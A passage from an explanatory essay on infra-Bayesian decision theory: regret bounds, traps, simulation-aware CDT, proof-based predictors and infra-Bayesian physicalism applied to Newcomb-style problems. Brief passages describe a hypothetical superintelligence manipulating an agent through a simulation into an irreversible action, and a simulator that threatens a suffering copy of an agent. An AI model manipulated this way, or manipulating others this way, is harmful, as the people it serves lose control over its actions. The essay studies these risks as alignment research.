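- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too abruptly.
- A finite list of unknown numbers identifies the hypothesis, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value and plays the best option under that hypothesis until the average outcome allows it to discard a substantial part of the set. The agent loses nothing by following this optimistic hypothesis if it is correct, and gets evidence against it if it is wrong in a way that reduces its reward.

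With the right settings, the regret is of order

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term that barely grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of unknown parameters and D_W is the number of independent equations. R measures the size of the parameters on a suitable scale, and S measures how sharply the solutions of the equations cut through the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. The number of options doesn't appear, so it can even be infinite. Average regret shrinks like 1/√N, which means that the agent needs four times as many rounds to halve it. If there is a positive gap between hypotheses that recommend different options, the regret grows only logarithmically.

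The second assumption excludes some natural hypotheses about predictors, such as "Omega is right at least 90% of the time". Kosoy notes that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

Appel and Kosoy develop a more general theory around a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. An agent that chooses among its options at random can hardly distinguish its current beliefs from hypotheses that predict almost the same outcomes for those choices. The coefficient measures how much regret the agent risks under such hypotheses if it sets the probabilities of its options as well as possible. If the coefficient shrinks like a power of the permitted difference in predictions, and the agent can form good enough estimates, the class of hypotheses is learnable in their stricter sense. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly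 than every power, the class is not learnable.

The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor, and the algorithm sets the market's forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The forecasts can't keep violating a true hypothesis, because its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth.

The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an option whose actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with this guarantee, so without the pessimistic bettor nothing would correct the forecast.

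| Work | Hypotheses | Main growth of regret | Polynomial-time learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations on the average outcome | D_Z² √N | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear equations, with finitely many options and outcomes | D_Z √N | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes with h steps, s states and a actions | h √(s³aN) | Not shown |
| *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | Linear equations, with options and outcomes in Euclidean balls and a linear reward | √N times a polynomial factor | Yes |

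The table omits logarithmic factors and some geometric constants. For the problem with episodes, the best earlier bound grew like N^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √N bound for this problem.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* also proves that several small generalizations of its special case are NP-hard, so efficient learners for them are unlikely to exist. The regret rate for the special case cannot be much improved, because that case includes ordinary linear bandits, for which regret of order √N is unavoidable.

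Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem fits this special case. Let the agent's option be the probability p of one-boxing, and let y be 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. The reward, averaged over the agent's randomization, is 5(1 − p) + 10y, which is linear in both p and y. The class can contain the following hypotheses.

| Average of y | Guaranteed reward | Best p |
|---|---|---|
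| Equal to p | 5 + 5p | 1 |
| Equal to ½ | 10 − 5p | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 5 − 5p | 0 |

If the first hypothesis is true, the regret per round is 5(1 − p), so a learner with low average regret must one-box with an average probability approaching 1. It earns nearly 10 a round, while value-based learners that keep exploring end up with 5 in the same problem.

The agent learns to one-box mainly because it compares policies instead of actions, and credal sets contribute little. An ordinary bandit learner that treated each value of p as an option would also learn to one-box, because the average reward is a linear function of p. Credal sets become useful when some other part of the problem follows no rule that the agent can learn.

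### Hypotheses with contradictions

These regret bounds apply only to plain credal sets. Every option must have at least one possible distribution, so the bounds don't cover hypotheses in which probability mass vanishes when the agent contradicts a prediction. The encodings of XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and transparent boxes in the newer notation all rely on vanishing mass.

An agent can avoid contradictions by treating each policy for an episode as a separate option. In counterfactual mugging, for example, paying and refusing each have an ordinary distribution over payoffs. The agent can learn even the full-box version of the transparent problem if Omega's predictions are exact. It commits to one of the four policies at the start of each episode, records which one it used, and finds that two of them earn $1,000,000.

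However, an agent that sees one of 20 signals and then chooses between two actions has more than a million policies. Kosoy regards such an approach as blind trial and error, when the point is to exploit regularities in the world. At the time of her remark, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the state machines that represent these problems, though she thought it very likely that one exists. The later bounds in the table do not fill this gap.

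Aryal and colleagues do not fill this gap either. In their Newcomb experiment, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. Their agent one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and two-boxes when it is below, which is optimal. But they write that "there is nothing to be learned", because the agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start. They report similar success in Death in Damascus.

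### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

A learner can safely experiment only if it can recover from the results. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, the opaque box is always full. Under the second, Omega fills the box until the agent first takes both boxes, and then never fills it again. The agent sees the same thing under both hypotheses as long as it one-boxes.

A learner that ever two-boxes may lose $999,000 in every later round, while one that never does may forgo $1,000 in every round. No learner has vanishing average regret under both hypotheses, so the class is not learnable. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls such irreversible mistakes traps.

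An infra-Bayesian agent can still choose by its prior. Over a long game, it should take both boxes only if the second hypothesis has a weight below 0.1%. But how well it does then depends on whether that weight was sensible, and the guarantee for learnable classes does not apply.

The bandit bounds assume that each option has the same credal set in every round, which rules out traps. Murphy can respond to the agent's past actions, but only within that set. The best option therefore still guarantees V_H in the next round, however badly the agent has chosen so far.

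Aryal and colleagues tested a milder danger. Their agents choose between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and another that does so with probability 0.7. The agents don't know which is which. In a risky world, choosing the better arm occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky.

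| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Knightian uncertainty protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but when the danger was rare, the agent lost much more reward than it would have with a correct prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiment is evidence of robustness, not of the kind of learning the theory is meant to achieve.

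### Predictors that react to the whole future

Suppose Omega fills today's box only if the agent will one-box today and in each of the next 99 rounds. Two-boxing once as an experiment then leaves 100 boxes empty and costs the agent $99,999,000. Spread over ten million rounds, this is about $10 a round, so a patient agent can afford it.

Suppose Omega fills the boxes only for an agent that will one-box forever. If the agent will ever two-box, even once as a late experiment, every box is empty from the first round. An agent that never experiments cannot distinguish this Omega from a world where the boxes are always full. This is again a trap, except that the agent's losses begin before it makes the mistake.

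Kosoy and Appel's 2020 posts exclude such predictors with a continuity condition. If two policies agree for the first n steps, the sets of distributions they lead to must become arbitrarily close as n grows. This allows an Omega that looks 100 rounds ahead but excludes one that looks ahead forever.

The encoding with Nirvana shows why the condition matters. Against an agent that always one-boxes, Murphy can hard-code the prediction that it will one-box for n rounds and then two-box. The agent finds n empty boxes and reaches Nirvana in round n + 1, when it contradicts the prediction. Infinite Nirvana deters Murphy from choosing any particular n. But the theory requires closed sets of environments, so the set must also contain the limit as n goes to infinity, where the boxes are always empty and Nirvana never arrives. Murphy chooses this limit, so one-boxing is worth $0 a round and two-boxing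 is worth $1,000. The agent therefore two-boxes, although always one-boxing would have earned it $1 million a round.

### Problems that occur only once

Regret bounds guarantee little in the first few rounds, and nothing useful in a problem the agent faces only once. They also guarantee little to an agent that heavily discounts future rewards. Suppose Omega fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing today costs $1,000 and brings $1,000,000 tomorrow, so an agent that values tomorrow's money at less than a thousandth of today's should take both boxes.

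In an online discussion, Kosoy accepted this conclusion for an agent that really prefers short-term gain. Another participant replied that a predictor with access to the agent's source code could be right even in the first round. A one-boxer would then be richer immediately, so impatience could not justify two-boxing. The participant also raised the case of a last round that everyone can foresee, when the agent has no future rewards left to protect.

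Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right in the first round. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and it would then have learned that one-boxing pays. She is interested in agents that start out ignorant, which need to be patient to have time to learn.

That answers the objection for an agent with relevant experience. An agent that is new to predictors, or that believes what someone has told it about Omega, has to rely on its prior. It may still choose well, but because of its prior rather than a learning guarantee.

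The same discussion covered a predictor with less computing power than the agent. The agent could work out the prediction and then defy it, but this might make it unpredictable and lose it the predictor's cooperation. Kosoy's solution for repeated play is a hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no programs that need a lot of computation. Under this hypothesis, the agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is guaranteed the $300 for mutual cooperation in every round. If it cannot exploit the predictor, $300 is also the most it can get, so it learns to keep its reasoning simple enough to predict.

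### Whether decision theories should have to learn

Kosoy gave another reply to the critic who thought infra-Bayesianism yields one-boxing only after someone has built that answer into the problem. She said that causal and evidential decision theory ignore learning and assume the agent already knows how the world works, in exactly the form the theory needs. She therefore called them "too toyish" and proposed reinforcement learning as the proper classical theory to compare with infra-Bayesianism. The critic accepted the point about learning, as does Matolcsi.

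This is a good reply to anyone who prefers CDT or EDT, but it means that a defense of infra-Bayesianism must also show that agents can learn the hypotheses it uses for predictors. Existing bounds show this for plain credal sets under strong assumptions, but not for the encodings with contradictions.

Kosoy also uses learning to argue that agents should not have to succeed in problems that are not pseudocausal. A learner that observes something that one of its hypotheses rules out has to discard that hypothesis and act on the rest. In the full-box version with an exact Omega, an agent inclined to take both boxes should never see the million. If it does see the million, it has reason to discard the hypothesis that would have led it to take one box. Kosoy would therefore make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem, and give up some consistency between the agent's plans and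 its later choices in problems that are not pseudocausal.

The critic thought learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy answered that there is probably a theorem proving this impossible, though she did not state one. Any such theorem would have to exclude learners that commit to a whole plan in each episode and remember which plan they chose, because those learners do discover that one-boxing on a full box pays.

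## When the simulation is part of the agent's world

The encodings so far treat Omega's prediction as something the environment supplies. But if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, the copy is part of the world too. This raises two puzzles, since the agent might be the copy, or it might have enough computing power to work out what Omega predicted.

### An agent that may be the copy

*Dude, it's like you read my mind*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, argues that a reliable predictor must run something that amounts to a copy of the person it predicts. People can base their choice on anything, such as whether the words they remember from summer camp have an odd number of letters. A predictor that always gets the choice right must therefore get the memories right. The copy has the same thoughts as the original, so neither can tell which one it is. If the agent is the copy,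 its choice causes Omega to fill the box or leave it empty, with no influence running backwards in time.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* turns this into a calculation for Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The agent assigns probability ½ to being the copy, and wants the original to get as much money as possible either way. If it is the copy, it thinks the original is equally likely to take one box or both. If it is the original, it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

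| Choice | If the agent is the copy | If the agent is the original | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| Take both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

A CDT agent that reasons this way takes one box. Whatever it guesses about the original's choice and the box's contents, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the original. One-boxing is therefore better if the probability of being the copy exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

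The same reasoning supports paying in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs a copy of the agent only if the coin lands tails, and tells the copy that the coin landed heads. An agent told "heads" is then either the original, which loses $100 by paying, or the copy, whose payment earns the original $10,000. If the two cases are equally likely, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as its expected value before the toss.

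One commenter objected that CDT by definition does not let a choice affect an earlier prediction. The statistician Radford Neal, who had discussed the idea in a paper, replied that the copy chooses before Omega fills the box, so the influence runs forward in time. The agent is only ignorant of its place in the world, which does not prevent it from reasoning causally. Neal compared it to someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

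That reply seems right, but the argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the copy cares about the original's money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that this may be a weak point. A copy that cared only about the simulated money in front of it would take both boxes.

The second assumption is that Omega needs a copy of the agent. A reader told Aaronson that forecasting one choice might require only a small part of the brain, and that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Aaronson answered that the predictor must capture whatever the choice might be sensitive to. For a person with simple, stable reasons, that could be very little. An agent that is sure Omega used a questionnaire can be sure it is not the copy, so under CDT it should take both boxes. Under policy selection, it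 should take one box however Omega makes its prediction, as long as the prediction is accurate enough.

The calculation also gives the wrong value for the game. With an exact Omega, an agent that one-boxes receives $1,000,000 every time, not an average of $750,250. The error arises because the agent treats the copy and the original as choosing independently, although they run the same program.

### An agent that can predict Omega

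In the second puzzle, "agent simulates predictor", extra computing power seems like a disadvantage. *Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* credits Gary Drescher with describing the problem and Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model. The paper compares two cases in which the agent and Omega both reason by searching for mathematical proofs.

One searcher uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that everything PA proves is true. The searcher with ZFC has less computing power, since it considers only proofs up to a fixed length, while the searcher with PA has no limit.

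Omega looks for a proof that the agent will one-box or a proof that it will two-box, and fills the box only if it finds a proof that it will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

If the agent uses ZFC and Omega uses PA, the agent one-boxes:

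1. The agent's search is finite, so PA can follow it step by step and prove what the agent will do.
2. ZFC can prove this fact about PA, and can also prove that PA is never wrong. It follows in ZFC that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does.
3. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It cannot prove that any action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and Omega has filled it.

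If they swap methods, the agent has enough computing power to follow Omega's whole search. If Omega has filled the box, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If Omega has left it empty, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. Omega can prove this in advance, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

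A commenter noted that the agent with PA cannot prove Omega's axioms are consistent, so it arguably has no reason to trust the prediction and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent proves one-boxing would pay $0 and does not prove it would pay $1,000,000.

The agent loses because it computes the prediction before settling its own choice, and then treats the box's contents as fixed. A policy of one-boxing without running Omega's search would do better, because Omega could then prove that the agent one-boxes. Kosoy's proposal for repeated play has the same effect, because the agent learns that a weaker predictor cooperates only with agents that avoid long computations.

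### Hypotheses about programs and physics

Both puzzles concern programs that the world may or may not run. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory whose hypotheses directly describe which programs the world runs.

They had broader reasons for developing it. The laws of physics don't refer to any particular agent's camera, so an ordinary hypothesis based on them also needs "bridge rules" that translate physical states into observations. These rules are complicated and distort an agent's judgement of which hypotheses are simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black adds very little complexity to a description of the agent's observations, so the agent takes it seriously. In a description of the whole universe, the same hypothesis would be extremely contrived,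 because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

Bridge rules also expose the agent to manipulation by simulators. Kosoy and Appel imagine a purely hypothetical universe in which a superintelligence simulates the agent's surroundings. The superintelligence can give its simulation simpler bridge rules than the real world has, so the agent becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation. The superintelligence can then reward the agent for taking an irreversible action that serves the superintelligence's purposes.

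Kosoy explained the alternative to Filan in a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The agent knows its own source code and forms hypotheses about the whole universe. It then searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If a hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives in those places.

Formally, let Γ be the set of all possible assignments of outputs to a given collection of programs, including the programs that compute the agent's own choices. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis Θ is a supracontribution over pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ. It can therefore specify, for example, that a box is full if a certain program outputs "one box", without specifying what the program outputs. Different hypotheses may use different sets Φ, so one can describe the world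 in terms of particles and another in terms of everyday objects.

### One program and one bit

Suppose there is a single program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. In the Display world, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. In the Dark world, the lamp is always off.

The Display world has to run the program in some form, because its physical state depends on the output. The Dark world may never run it. The bridge transform extracts from a hypothesis whether the world runs the program. It adds a third entry, α, to each pair (y, x), which is the set of possible outputs compatible with what the physical world has computed. The world runs the program if α contains only the true output, and does not if α = {0, 1}.

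A contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

- The true output y is always in α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, replace each y with s(y), delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α from the rest. The result must belong to Θ.

The second condition means that however we change the mathematical facts the world has not computed, the hypothesis must still allow the result.

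In the Display world, if the output is 0 and the lamp is off, the program must be running. If it were not, α would be {0, 1}, and one could change the output to 1 while the lamp stayed off, but the hypothesis rules out output 1 with the lamp off. In the Dark world, the hypothesis allows the same change because the lamp is off for either output.

| Case with output 0 and the lamp off | Display world | Dark world |
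|---|---|---|
| Program runs, α = {0} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Program does not run, α = {0, 1} | Ruled out | Allowed |

The bridge transform never proves that a program is not running. In the Dark world, a more detailed description might reveal a tiny feature that depends on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry so that adding detail to a description can only narrow the agent's uncertainty about which programs run.

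Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions have a total variation distance of 0.7, so they overlap by 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program then has at most a 0.3 probability of not running. One can picture a world where the lamp's state is independent of the program's output 30% of the time and determined by it the other 70%.

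"Running" has a broad meaning here. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the theory as formalizing the view that something exists if a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way. An Omega that finds the agent's choice by proof, without executing the agent's code, still fills the box according to the program's output. The definition therefore counts the program as running, so the dispute over whether Omega needs a full emulation no longer matters.

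### Why a single distribution is not enough

A reader asked Kosoy whether the same construction could work with ordinary probability theory. She replied that under a precise distribution, more or less every program counts as always running.

For example, suppose the agent in the Dark world is certain that the program's output is 0. If the program were not running, one could change the output to 1, but that output has zero probability under the hypothesis. So the program counts as running even though its output doesn't affect the lamp. Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as computing because nobody can coherently vary the result.

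Expressing uncertainty as a single distribution hardly helps. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of ½. A contribution with a total mass of 1 cannot represent the program as not running, because changing every output to 0 would give 0 a probability of 1, and the hypothesis allows only ½. In this example, a contribution's total mass must fall short of 1 by at least the mass it assigns to "not running".

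With complete Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis contains every distribution over the outputs, so it allows these changes. The agent needs the same uncertainty about its own choices. If it had a precise distribution over them, most policies would contradict most of the probability mass. The agent would then have an incentive to act against its own predictions, as in the opaque-box problem when it is too sure that it will one-box.

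### Choosing a policy

To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform, keeps only the cases in which its own program behaves as the policy says, and takes the highest expected loss among them:

L(π) = max {E_θ[L] : θ ∈ Br(Θ), θ consistent with π}.

Here Br(Θ) is the bridge transform of Θ. The loss function depends only on the outputs of programs and on which programs run. It cannot refer to physical states directly, because different hypotheses describe them differently. For a selfish agent, receiving a million dollars counts as good because the world then runs the agent's program on a history that includes receiving the money.

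Under these definitions, the hypothesis for Newcomb's problem with an opaque box allows two cases. Either the agent's program outputs "one box" and the box is full, or it outputs "both" and the box is empty. The box's contents depend on the output, so the program runs in both cases. A one-boxing policy leaves only the first case, with a loss of 0, and a two-boxing policy leaves only the second, with a loss of 1, so the agent takes one box. This calculation doesn't use Nirvana.

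By the same calculation, the agent values one-boxing at the full $1,000,000 without needing to assign a probability to being the copy. The original and the copy run the same program on the same input, so a policy determines what both of them do. Kosoy makes a similar point about an agent that sees a red room. It matters only that the agent sees the room, not where the copy that sees it is located.

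The agent's policy does not control everything a simulator might do with its program. A simulator could run the program on a fake history, in which the agent "remembers" actions it would never have taken. Kosoy and Appel treat the agent as responsible for its choice after a history only if the world also runs the agent's program at the earlier points in that history and its choices there match the record. They also require the agent's computer to be working correctly. Standard UDT has no such restriction, but an agent that has to learn must be able to trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative because they have only one result in its favour.

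### What happens inside Omega's simulation

If running a program on a history is enough for the agent to experience that history, a selfish agent also cares about what happens to Omega's copy. Kosoy and Appel construct a loss function for selfish agents in which the best-off copy determines the loss. If the world stops running a copy early, they assign that copy the worst possible continuation.

The full-box version of transparent Newcomb shows the effect. Suppose an exact Omega shows its copy of the agent a full box, and fills the real box only if the copy takes one box. Omega may stop the copy as soon as it chooses, or let it collect its simulated winnings and react to them. The table gives the result for the best-off copy, counting the original as a copy. It assumes that the agent takes both boxes if the box is empty.

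| Choice when the box is full | What the original receives | Best-off copy if Omega stops the simulation | Best-off copy if the simulation continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If Omega stops the simulation, the agent takes one box. Like the acausal hypothesis, the physicalist hypothesis succeeds here because it keeps the link between the agent's policy and the contents of the box. If the simulation continues, the selfish agent takes both boxes, because it counts the simulated $1,001,000 as its own even though the original leaves with $1,000.

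Kosoy and Appel call this kind of discrepancy an artifact. They suggest two ways to avoid it but leave both for later work. One is to argue that the copies don't matter if Omega discontinues its simulations. The other is to design an unselfish loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality". The second resembles the assumption in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* that the copy wants the original to be rich. Under physicalism, the agent doesn't need to guess which copy it is, but the answer still depends on whose winnings it values.

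### Which predictor problems the theory covers

Kosoy and Appel's theorems cover situations without predictors of this kind. One shows that translating a causal hypothesis into physicalist form leaves a selfish agent's expected loss unchanged for every policy. It assumes that nobody uses the agent's computer to simulate the agent on any history except its actual past. Another allows the computer to run other programs, provided their outputs are independent of the agent's policy. An Omega that forecasts the agent's choice violates this condition.

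The 2021 account leaves pseudocausal problems, including the opaque-box problem and counterfactual mugging, for future research, and it contains no calculation for "agent simulates predictor". The framework can express that puzzle, since Omega's search and the agent's choice are both programs, but someone would still have to specify what the agent believes about Omega's output after computing part of it.

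Filan asked Kosoy whether physicalism would help with games in which the players can read each other's source code, since one player's program then runs, or is at least reasoned about, in two places. She answered that ordinary infra-Bayesianism already handles predictors, and that adding physicalism is similar to having a better prior. She expected to need physicalism for stranger cases, such as bargains between agents in separate universes that can only reason about each other.

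In later notes, Kosoy proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. Such an agent cannot in general learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because of traps, but with enough computing power it can learn about mathematics by running programs. The definition leaves out the side effects of running these programs, since an agent that took them into account could not experiment freely. She suspects that if Omega's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's action probabilities, the agent's choices will approach those of functional decision theory over many rounds.

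The notes also cover a repeated counterfactual mugging in which the "coin" is a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet computed. According to Kosoy, the agent will favour paying if each round uses a new fact, but not if every round uses the same one. Updateless reasoning would favour paying in both cases. She leaves the exact conditions to further research, so these claims are still conjectures.

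*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the framework to quantum theory but calls it "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy has since renamed the framework "formal computational realism", partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without accompanying beliefs about mathematics.

### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy wrote about a year after publication that the strongest objection to the theory was its monotonicity principle. The principle requires that the loss never increase when the world runs more programs. For a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room, it requires

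L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

Having neither experience must be the worst case, and having both must be the best. In general, the destruction of the whole universe is the worst possible outcome, and creating an extra, disconnected world never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, and extra copies of itself never make things worse.

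The principle follows from the fact that the bridge transform cannot show that a program is not running. Suppose being in the red room is terribly painful and has a loss of 1, while having no experience has a loss of 0.5. One policy leads to a world that runs the agent in the red room, and another leads to a world with no sign of this. The bridge transform still allows the second world to run the painful program, so the worst-case loss is 1 under both policies and the agent has no reason to prevent the pain. Any loss function that violates the principle leads to the same choices as some loss function that obeys it.

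Most people would prefer no experience to endless agony, and can imagine worlds that would be better not to exist. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, which they ranked roughly by plausibility:

1. Humans may not be perfect physicalists. People evolved without needing to see themselves as one part of an impartial universe, so a separate theory may be necessary for agents like them.
2. The formalism may be wrong. Keeping only the cases in which as few programs run as possible would remove the principle, but it would also spoil the way the bridge transform handles more detailed descriptions.
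3. An agent can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death no longer has to rank as the absolute worst case.
4. One could accept the consequences.

The third response changes what the agent believes about death but still does not let it rank a painful life below certain non-existence. The fourth may be less harmful in practice than it seems. Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that learns a person's preferences and then applies them under the principle. This AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but they argue that something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, although it would usually have no incentive to.

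### Removing the principle

Kosoy later found a modification that doesn't need monotonicity. A hypothesis now directly describes which programs run, and it has to meet a weaker consistency condition. Roughly, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must either all run or all not run. The condition does not require a hypothesis to allow that any given program might be running.

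A "conservative" bridge transform builds such hypotheses from a theory of physics. It assumes that a program does not run unless the hypothesis requires it to. The program still runs in the Display world, but in the Dark world the transform keeps only the case in which it does not. The agent facing the red room now has a loss of 1 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, so it avoids the pain.

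*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents the theory both rigorously and informally, and its non-monotonic version is meant to allow such preferences. This makes the framework a far more plausible model of human values, and it also affects predictor problems. Under the monotonicity principle, a selfish agent has no reason to fear a simulator that threatens to create a suffering copy of it, because an extra copy can never increase its loss. Without the principle, the agent's loss function can count the copy's suffering, so the threat can influence its choice.

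Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one is not, since the program might affect some detail the agent has not examined. A monotonic agent already allows for this possibility in its worst case. This is a problem for an agent that uses the conservative transform, because it assumes the painful program is absent until it has a reason to think otherwise. If the program was running all along, the agent's guarantee fails.

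Kosoy has also described a "transcartesian" AI, which avoids the problem by giving its user, rather than itself, a privileged place in the universe. Its loss can then depend on the user's history of actions and observations without obeying the monotonicity principle. But its hypotheses again need bridge rules, this time for the user, so it may believe in a simulation that a physicalist agent would dismiss. Kosoy does not regard this as a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same simulation hypothesis convincing.
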